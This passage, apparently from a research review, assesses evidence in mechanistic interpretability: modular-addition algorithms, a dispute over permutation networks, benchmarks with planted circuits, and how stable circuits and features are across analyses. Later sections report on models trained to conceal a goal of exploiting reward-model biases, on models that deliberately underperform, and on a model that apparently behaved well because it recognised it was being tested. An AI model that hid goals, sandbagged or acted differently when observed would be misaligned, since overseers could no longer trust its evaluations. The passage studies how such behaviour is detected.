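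The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w sets the angle between neighbouring numbers. It combines two numbers using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

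On an ordinary clock, w is 30 degrees. To add 10 and 3, the network would start with the cosine and sine of 300 degrees (0.5 and −0.87) and of 90 degrees (0 and 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which correspond to 30 degrees, the angle of 1 o'clock. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, the answer 2 scores 0.87, and the answer 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

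With 113 numbers on a single circle, the two closest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. The network uses five circles with different values of w, so the scores add up at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Several kinds of evidence support this explanation. A sum of five such waves accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any of the five makes the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything else in the logits reduces the loss by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from simple formulas. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. This test is demanding because the formulas had to supply the right value for every input.

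The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues understand why the network suddenly began to get new sums right long after it had memorised its training examples, a pattern called grokking. They measured how well the five waves worked on their own at each stage of training and found that the mechanism for adding had developed gradually before the sudden improvement.

### Another algorithm for the same task

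In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that similar networks can add without using the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. When they trained a transformer whose attention could not vary with the input, it also placed the numbers on circles but used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers and finds which slice of the circle it lies in. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies 15 degrees clockwise from 12, and doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different.

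Researchers can use this weakness to tell the two algorithms apart. For each circle, the Pizza algorithm multiplies the Clock's score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. Both 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 make 1 o'clock, and the Clock gives that answer a score of 1 for both sums. The Pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3.

The network with fixed attention showed this dependence on distance. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its logits. The Clock formula explained about 75 per cent, even though the network was not using the Clock algorithm. A researcher who tested only the Clock formula might have taken 75 per cent as support for the wrong algorithm.

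Zhong and colleagues then varied how much attention could depend on the input. Networks with more flexible attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm, and those with less tended to learn the Pizza algorithm. But of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent arranged their numbers in clear circles at all. The others used arrangements such as lines and three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. So a researcher who knows two algorithms for a task may still not know how a newly trained network performs it.

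*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out a more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers. This description may be correct for both, but predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong still requires knowing whether it uses Clock or Pizza.

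### The dispute over permutations

Two research teams can study the same small network and disagree about its algorithm. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement (or permutation) after another gives one of the same 120. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to compute the result of combining two permutations. Permutations combined this way form what mathematicians call a group, as do the hours on a clock face under addition.

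Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. Its score for a possible answer c is

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for permutation a, c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This sum is largest when c is correct. For clock faces, the matrices are rotations and the formula is twice the one Nanda and colleagues found.

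Two patterns predicted by this formula explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits. Removing the part of the hidden activations that matched the main matrix product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the parts that matched only one of the two inputs made no difference.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same task and type of network but found no matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is 1 if the permutation is even (takes an even number of swaps) and −1 if it is odd. One neuron receives this number for the first permutation and its negative for the second. If both permutations are even or both are odd, the inputs cancel and the combined permutation is even. If the first is even and the second odd, the inputs add up to 2 and the neuron becomes active, which shows that the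 result is odd. If the first is odd and the second even, the inputs add up to −2, which the network turns into 0, so the network needs a second neuron to detect that case.

According to Stander and colleagues, other neurons work the same way for facts such as "object 1 ends up in place 5". Their inputs cancel when the fact is true of the combined permutation, so if a neuron is active, its fact is false. The 25 facts of this kind are enough to identify any permutation. Each neuron responds the same way to all permutations within certain sets, called cosets, which is why this became known as the coset explanation.

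Stander and colleagues found this pattern in more than 99 per cent of neurons. Removing the neurons without it left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. They also correctly predicted the effects of several interventions, and argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fit cosets equally well.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both earlier explanations described individual neurons correctly but didn't show how the neurons work together. In the most common case, the weights contain five evenly spaced vectors, and the matrix for each permutation just rearranges them. Each neuron deals with one pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. Each earlier explanation had described one consequence of this structure.

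Wu and colleagues also showed that the interventions could not have settled the dispute. They repeated them on networks that add on a clock face with 53 numbers. Because 53 is prime, there are no useful cosets, so the coset explanation must be false for these networks. The results were nevertheless similar:

| Intervention | Accuracy on permutations | Accuracy on addition with 53 numbers |
|---|---|---|
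| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the representations of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Let neurons respond to negative sums as they do to positive ones | 100% | 99.88% |

An intervention supports an explanation only if the result would probably have been different had the explanation been false. Stander and colleagues made correct predictions, but someone who assumed a different algorithm would have made correct predictions too.

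The best evidence for the new explanation came from turning it into a proof of accuracy, an approach Gross and colleagues had introduced. Wu and colleagues did this for 100 networks trained on permutations. Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. Proofs based on the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. This does not refute the coset explanation, since Wu and colleagues admit they may have made its proof more pessimistic than necessary.

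The new explanation also accounts for a result that Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. Their networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. Wu and colleagues found that the first set shuffles as few as 5 vectors, while the second shuffles at least 10 and so needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

For about half of the networks, however, even the new explanation gave no guarantee. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks did not fully match it, for example because they left out some of the pairs of vectors. Yet all 100 networks had the properties the two earlier groups reported, so checking for those properties would not have revealed that anything was missing.

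In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use the dispute to argue for continuous public review of interpretability research. They attribute the contradiction to inconsistent methods, but the two groups had used the same task and type of network. Review would have helped most if someone had asked for an experiment whose result would contradict one of the explanations.

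### Planted mechanisms

Researchers can avoid such disputes by choosing the mechanism themselves. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers then know which components carry out each step, so they can count how many of the right connections a search method finds and how many wrong ones it adds. The circuits that passed all of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests came from transformers built this way.

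In a network whose weights were written by a compiler, unlike a trained one, most weights are zero and each part has one clear function. For InterpBench (2024), Rohan Gupta and colleagues therefore trained transformers to follow a chosen algorithm. Their procedure swaps activations during training and rewards effects that match those in the algorithm. It also penalizes any effect on the output from parts outside the planned circuit. The resulting weights are more realistic, and the circuit is still known.

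MIB, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on an InterpBench model and several ordinary language models. The best methods for finding circuits were of the same kinds as EAP and Edge-SP. In a separate test of locating the variables of a proposed algorithm, distributed alignment search did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

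These rankings are useful for choosing a method, but only the InterpBench model has a known circuit. On the ordinary models, MIB scores circuits by forms of faithfulness, which can give the worse of two circuits a higher score.

### Transformers with few connections

Another approach is to let the mechanism form in training but make the result easier to understand. Barez and colleagues class this as interpretability by design. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while leaving it able to do the task.

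One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit Gao and colleagues found, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. They could follow every step through individual connections. On average, their circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary transformers with similar overall performance.

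Gao and colleagues' models learned these algorithms in training, whereas programmers choose the algorithms in Tracr's models. Their circuits are therefore better evidence that training can produce mechanisms people can read. But forcing more weights to zero makes a model less capable, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. An ordinary model may also close quotations differently from a sparse one, and they have only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones.

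### Blind audits

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden goal without being told what it was, a question that matters for safety. They trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit many of these biases and to conceal this. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models.

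Four teams had three days to investigate a model without knowing its goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not find it.

This result shows that interpretability can contribute to a successful audit, but not how much. The losing team had neither the weights nor the training data, which included documents describing the biases. A fair test of interpretability would compare a team that had the weights and the training data with a team that had only the data.

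Later audits have made such comparisons easier by using more models and automated investigators. For AuditBench, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. They gave an AI agent different sets of tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that sent the model a wide range of prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent.

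In an audit led by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. A second team could not reliably tell these models from the honest ones. Probes were more promising than reading the models' answers, but other behaviours that the first team had trained into the models could make the probes inaccurate. Further training on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full abilities, although it sometimes improved honest models too. Because some of the models were honest, the audit was a better test of claims that a behaviour is absent than an audit in which every model has a hidden behaviour.

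### From built models to ordinary ones

Failures on networks whose mechanism is known generalize to other models better than successes do. The interventions in the table gave the expected results even for a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, so similar results would be weak evidence for a similar explanation of a large model, which researchers know less about and can test on fewer inputs. The Clock formula's 75 per cent is likewise a reason for caution about any explanation judged only by how much variation it accounts for.

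Success on small networks carries over less well to language models, because language models perform many tasks at once and are harder to study. Stander and colleagues say their project was difficult even though they could test every possible input and the mathematics of the task was well developed. Nanda and colleagues report that it took considerable manual work to analyse a network that solves one task with one circuit.

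Designers can also plant only the mechanisms they think of. Nobody had described the Pizza algorithm before Zhong and colleagues found it in a trained network, so nobody could have put it in a benchmark. A method that recovers every compiled program may still miss an unfamiliar algorithm.

Hidden goals raise a similar problem, because the way researchers plant a goal affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, models that learned a behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour. A goal that arose by accident in ordinary training might have no documents describing it and no single training stage that produced it. A method that finds 80 per cent of planted goals therefore may not find 80 per cent of accidental ones.

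## Repeated analyses of the same model

A second researcher can repeat an analysis even when there is no known mechanism to compare the explanation against. If two competent analysts reach different explanations of the same behaviour, one may be wrong, each may have described part of the mechanism, or the model may produce the behaviour in several ways. If they agree, both may still be wrong, because they may have used the same faulty method.

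### One task, 15,840 analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much a circuit depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was indirect object identification, the one with Mary and John. Mahale varied seven choices:

- the method for scoring each connection's importance
- the type of ablation
- the altered sentences that supply replacement activations
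- the measure of performance
- the threshold that determines how large the circuit is
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which here selects the prompts

Every option came from published code. Mahale planned 18,480 combinations, but one scoring method crashed on every run, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a statement like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The main version of the statement says whether the circuit is mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed.

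Mahale summarised the statements with two numbers. The *flip rate* is the probability that two analyses chosen at random give different statements. The *modal share* is the proportion of analyses that give the commonest statement. If N analyses produce several statements, and n of them give a particular one, then

flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all statements) ÷ N(N − 1)

modal share = largest n ÷ N

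Suppose ten analysts study a model, and seven attribute a behaviour to early layers, two to late layers and one to middle layers. The modal share is 70 per cent. Of the N(N − 1) = 90 ordered pairs of analysts, 7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 44 agree, so the flip rate is 1 − 44/90, or 51 per cent. About half of the pairs disagree, even though most analysts give the same answer.

Under Mahale's rule, a claim is fit to file only if its modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the share of dissenting analyses that a regulator will tolerate. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, the ten analysts' claim fails because its modal share is 70 per cent, below the required 80.

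For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2 per cent and the modal share 41.1 per cent, so the claim failed at all three tolerances that Mahale had set in advance (5, 10 and 20 per cent). A simpler statement with two possible versions also failed, with a modal share of 72.9 per cent. Making every analyst use the same measure of performance lowered the flip rate more than standardising any other choice, but only to 59.4 per cent.

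The circuits also had few connections in common. Mahale measured the overlap between pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median overlap was 4 per cent.

### The effect of circuit size

These figures partly reflect differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. A third of them had 10, and more than a quarter had 10,000, so about 18 per cent of all pairs consist of one circuit of the smallest size and one of the largest. Such a pair can overlap by at most 0.1 per cent, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

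Circuit size also affects how to read the statements. The most common was "early layers, distributed", followed by "late layers, sparse" at 28.5 per cent. Mahale calls these contradictory, and as filed they are, but they could describe parts of the same mechanism. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, heads that detect the repeated name pass information to later heads that copy the other name. A ten-connection circuit might include only the copying step, while a larger one includes the earlier steps too.

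When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5 per cent. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 42.3 per cent, so the discovery methods do find something about the model. But the 27.5 per cent averages very different rates, between 34 and 58 per cent for circuits of up to 2,000 connections and zero for larger ones. Agreement among the largest circuits is unremarkable, since random circuits of that size also always produce a single statement. They touch every attention head and feed-forward block, so the program has little to distinguish them by.

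Mahale acknowledges other limits. The threshold rule discarded far more circuits under some performance measures than others, so one measure accounts for 52 per cent of the results instead of the planned 25. The study covers only one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it by August 2026. He does not predict whether larger models would give more or less stable results.

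### Different circuits that do the same job

Two circuits can have different connections and still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in five Pythia models, using a version of the repeated-sequence task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and should predict the target. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran the search method ACDC on three samples for each condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

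The average overlap between circuits from different bands ranged from 76 per cent in the smallest model to 37 per cent in the largest. Circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped only 1 to 3 percentage points more, so these figures are weak evidence that the models copy rare and common words differently.

To test what the differences did, Makou and colleagues then took the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one band. The additions improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of a full circuit's accuracy. The researchers call this *phantom specialization* because the circuits look specialised but do the same job.

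To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Separate ablations showed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on feed-forward blocks. This time, the connections found for only one cue did not help with the other.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

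Mahale anticipated the objection that the GPT-2 circuits might also be interchangeable, and answered it by comparing which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts. Circuits can agree by chance, however, so Mahale also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two circuits are each right on 80 per cent of prompts and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 64 per cent and both are wrong on 4 per cent, so they would agree on 68 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, κ is 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 0.5. Mahale's circuits had a κ of 0.015, so almost all of their agreement could be due to chance. Mahale concluded that they were not interchangeable.

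Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78 to 93 per cent, uncorrected for chance, for all but the smallest model. Their circuits were right on about 88 to 96 per cent of prompts, and circuits that accurate would agree on 79 to 92 per cent even if their errors were unrelated, so the two studies hardly disagree on this measure. The evidence that the Pythia circuits do the same job comes from the transfer tests, which Mahale did not run.

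A κ near zero is also weak evidence that circuits use different mechanisms. Mahale's least accurate circuits were right 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance for a choice between two names, so there is no reason to expect their errors to coincide. The most accurate were right 95 per cent of the time, and κ was still below 0.05 at every size. This is stronger evidence, because circuits with the same mechanism should tend to fail on the same difficult prompts. But some of these circuits' few errors may come from the replacement activations around them.

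The studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, whereas Mahale mostly changed the method. Both findings could be right if changing the words produces interchangeable circuits and changing the method produces circuits that capture different parts of a mechanism.

Running the transfer tests on Mahale's circuits would help settle this. Researchers could choose accurate circuits of equal size that led to conflicting statements, then test them on the same new prompts with the same ablation. If the connections that most of the circuits share recover nearly all their accuracy, the conflict is mainly about which extra connections each analysis kept. Testing the circuits on sentences that set the position signal against the name signal, like those Wang and colleagues used, could then show whether they rely on the same information. Calculating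 κ for the Pythia circuits would allow the two sets of circuits to be compared on that measure too.

### New samples and new wording

Instability can also come from the choice of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like a poll result. They used the EAP family of methods on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. To imitate drawing new samples, they used bootstrapping, building 100 datasets by picking prompts at random from the original one, allowing repeats.

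The average overlap between circuits was 56 per cent under bootstrapping, 79 per cent with newly generated datasets and 80 per cent with paraphrased prompts. These averages are not fully comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out one of the tasks, and it would be surprising if paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling the same prompts did.

Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On one task, a circuit found with different settings overlapped by only 7 per cent with the most typical circuit. But the circuits in that comparison had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Their disagreement shows that the method can fail, but it is little evidence about whether two good explanations would agree.

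Méloux and colleagues also separated variation in the model from errors in the method. When they measured a connection's effect exactly, it typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. When they used EAP, a faster approximation, the variation often exceeded the average. More prompts or better approximations could reduce the error in the estimated average, but a connection may still matter more on some prompts than on others.

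Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found evidence of both kinds of variation. When they used a better method of scoring connections, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before. But rewording could still change which circuit they found. On a task where GPT-2 small has to match a verb to its subject, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a circuit covering every way of phrasing a task may be impossible to find. Given the Pythia results, though, low overlap alone does not show that the mechanisms differ. To show that, a circuit from one group of templates would also have to fail on the other.

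### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Features vary between analyses too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They matched each feature in one with a feature in the other and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it back.

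By this test, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features in Pythia 160M and 30 per cent in the larger Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Some unmatched features had clear meanings. One with no close match in another autoencoder responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, and its description scored 0.85 out of 1. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary of features is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

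In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to study the features that do not reappear across runs. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in no more than 5 per cent. The unstable features were mostly about surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them damaged the reconstructed activations and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

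However, the unstable features together covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The researchers reproduced this effect with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which they confined to a plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run. They also found the plane, but divided it differently each time, so a feature in it had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. A claim about the region such features cover can therefore be reliable even if the label on a single direction is not.

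Repeating the training also showed that few features were stable in a GPT-2 with random weights, even though many had descriptions that scored well. The most stable design is not necessarily the best. An older type of autoencoder had 81 per cent stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

### When disagreement counts against an explanation

How much damage a disagreement does depends on its cause and on what the explanation claims:

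| Result of repeating the analysis | Likely cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits differ but work on each other's prompts | Several sets of connections are enough for the task | No single circuit is the only correct one, but they may share an algorithm |
| Circuits become more alike with more prompts or better scoring | Errors in estimation | One analysis is too little evidence |
| Circuits for different wordings fail on each other's prompts | The model uses different mechanisms | The explanation covers a narrower target behaviour |
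| Two explanations predict different effects of one intervention | At least one is wrong | The experiment can refute one of them |

The Pythia circuits belong in the first row. When Makou and colleagues repeated the search, most of the connections found in only one condition did not reappear, so it would be wrong to claim that each is essential. But almost all the heads in the standard induction mechanism were in the part common to every condition. The claim that these models copy by induction therefore still holds, even though the repeated search did not reproduce the exact list of connections.

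Redundancy in the list of connections does not prove that the model has independent backup mechanisms. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero, which should not happen if a complete second mechanism remained. Makou and colleagues leave the question open and say that researchers would have to ablate several circuits to answer it. The difference matters for safety because disabling one of two independent mechanisms for a dangerous behaviour does not prevent it.

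### Making analyses easier to repeat

One remedy is to run the search several times and keep only what recurs. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical guarantee. The method deletes a random portion of the prompts, searches for a circuit using the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. If a large enough majority of runs agree on a connection, the method certifies it as in or out of the circuit. Otherwise it marks the connection as undecided and leaves it out.

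The guarantee is that the majority verdict on a certified connection would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r prompts. If the method deletes each prompt with probability p and requires a majority of τ, then

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

For indirect object identification, the researchers used p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, which gives log 0.6 ÷ log 0.95 = 9.96, so r is 9. The certified circuit had 58 per cent fewer connections than the ordinary one and was just as accurate on new prompts. It still had about 4,200 connections, far too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

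Anani and colleagues' guarantee covers changes to the prompts but not to the ablation, the scoring method or the measure of performance. In Mahale's study, the prompt sample mattered least of the seven choices, and fixing it lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A method with a consistent bias would produce the same wrong circuit on every subset, and the procedure would certify it.

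Reporting uncertainty takes less work. Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrapped datasets, and tentatively suggest 80 per cent as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of 100 connections each would need to share 89 to reach that minimum. The Pythia circuits that did the same job mostly fell below it, so a circuit that misses the threshold may still reveal the right mechanism. The figure is most useful as a warning against interpreting individual connections.

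Mahale's filing rule covers more sources of disagreement because it includes choices of method. But the company filing the claim would have to list the choices that a competent analyst could defend, and it could raise its modal share by omitting those that produce a different finding. A regulator would need to check the list. The rule also measures only agreement, so a vague statement that fits almost any circuit would pass easily.

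Pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing the results, makes it harder for an analyst to try many settings and present only the neatest circuit. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the choices, the program that writes the statements, and the thresholds for success, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. Mahale reported that one of the registered predictions, that the circuits would be no more or less stable than random ones, was wrong. Even with pre-registration, two analysts can register different plans and reach different explanations.

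## Evidence from practical use in safety work

Analysts who disagree about how a model works can compare their explanations by what each one lets people do. A good explanation might help an engineer predict the model's response to an unfamiliar prompt, detect misbehaviour that is not apparent from its answers, or repair a fault. These tests concern the behaviour of the whole model, so unlike faithfulness scores, they do not depend on how researchers ablated the rest of the network. However, a tool can work for reasons its makers have misunderstood, so passing such a test does not prove that an explanation is correct.

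### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic draw *attribution graphs* to trace how a large model reaches a particular answer. They first built these graphs for a study of an 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) then applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

An attribution graph is a diagram of a *replacement model*, a copy of the original model in which features replace the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input rather than to reconstruct an activation from itself. Each feature reads its input at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and later ones. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features.

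The copy is imperfect, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They record where its activations differ from the original model's and add the differences back as *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. They also take the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, directly from the original model's run.

With the errors and attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the copy, which the graph shows as arrows. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 4 from features for Texas, 3 from features for naming a capital, 1 directly from a feature for Dallas, and 2 from error nodes. Texas then accounts for 40 per cent of the total input of 10, and the 20 per cent from error nodes is unexplained. The researchers then remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little,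 and group features with related meanings by hand.

### Capitals and rhymes

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could use a memorised association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both mechanisms in the graph, as a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

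The researchers settled on their feature labels and groups before testing the graph on the original model. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

Lindsey and colleagues inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value. A transcoder's features are never negative on ordinary text, so these experiments do not meet the matching condition for mechanisms. A swap provides better evidence. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, identified the features for California, and activated them in the Dallas run while inhibiting the Texas ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Damaging the model alone would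 be unlikely to produce the capital of California. Some swaps with places other than US states needed stronger activations, which suggests to the researchers that those features fit the mechanism less naturally.

The other task was to write a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise the line and find a rhyme at the end.

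To test whether the model used these features, the researchers suppressed them and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break, so the "green" feature does not simply make the model say "green" wherever it is active. This is good evidence that the model planned the final word in this poem. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the others, or the model may not always plan.

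### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, which they call a biased sample, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. They present the examples as proof that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. The results therefore support the claim that the model sometimes plans ahead or reasons in two steps, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does so.

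An attribution graph that takes its attention patterns from the original run cannot explain how those patterns arose. In the indirect object circuit, this would leave a central part of the mechanism unexplained, because S-inhibition heads work by changing where later heads attend.

Some of the interventions are also weaker checks than they seem. The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. Only effects on later features and on the model's answer can contradict it. Lindsey and colleagues accept this and treat changes in the answer as their most important evidence.

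An explanation can also suggest a repair. A preliminary report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examines how "harm pressure" can make Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. The model's accuracy fell from 100 to 48.1 per cent, and steering a single refusal feature raised it to 93 per cent. The repair supports the claim that refusal was involved in the errors. It is weaker evidence that this feature caused them, since steering can compensate for a fault elsewhere.

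### Awareness of being tested

Interpretability was used more directly in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing tests. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have been behaving well in order to pass.

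A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from a model's activations, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8 per cent. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the direction that worked was the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

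The interpretation of this result depends on what the direction represents. If it represents caution in general, subtracting it would also make the model behave worse, and the original 0 per cent might have been genuine. Subtracting the direction could also increase misbehaviour by damaging the model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues consider ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. One control is to subtract unrelated directions of the same length and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. Another is to record activations along the direction on a range of prompts and check that they are high on tests and low on equally delicate requests from real users.

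Even with those controls, 8 per cent would not be an estimate of how often the released model misbehaves. The figure could be too low because the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness, or too high because it put the model into a state that users will not encounter. The experiment does justify concluding that a score of 0 per cent on those tests was not good evidence of safe behaviour elsewhere.

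### Features in a system card

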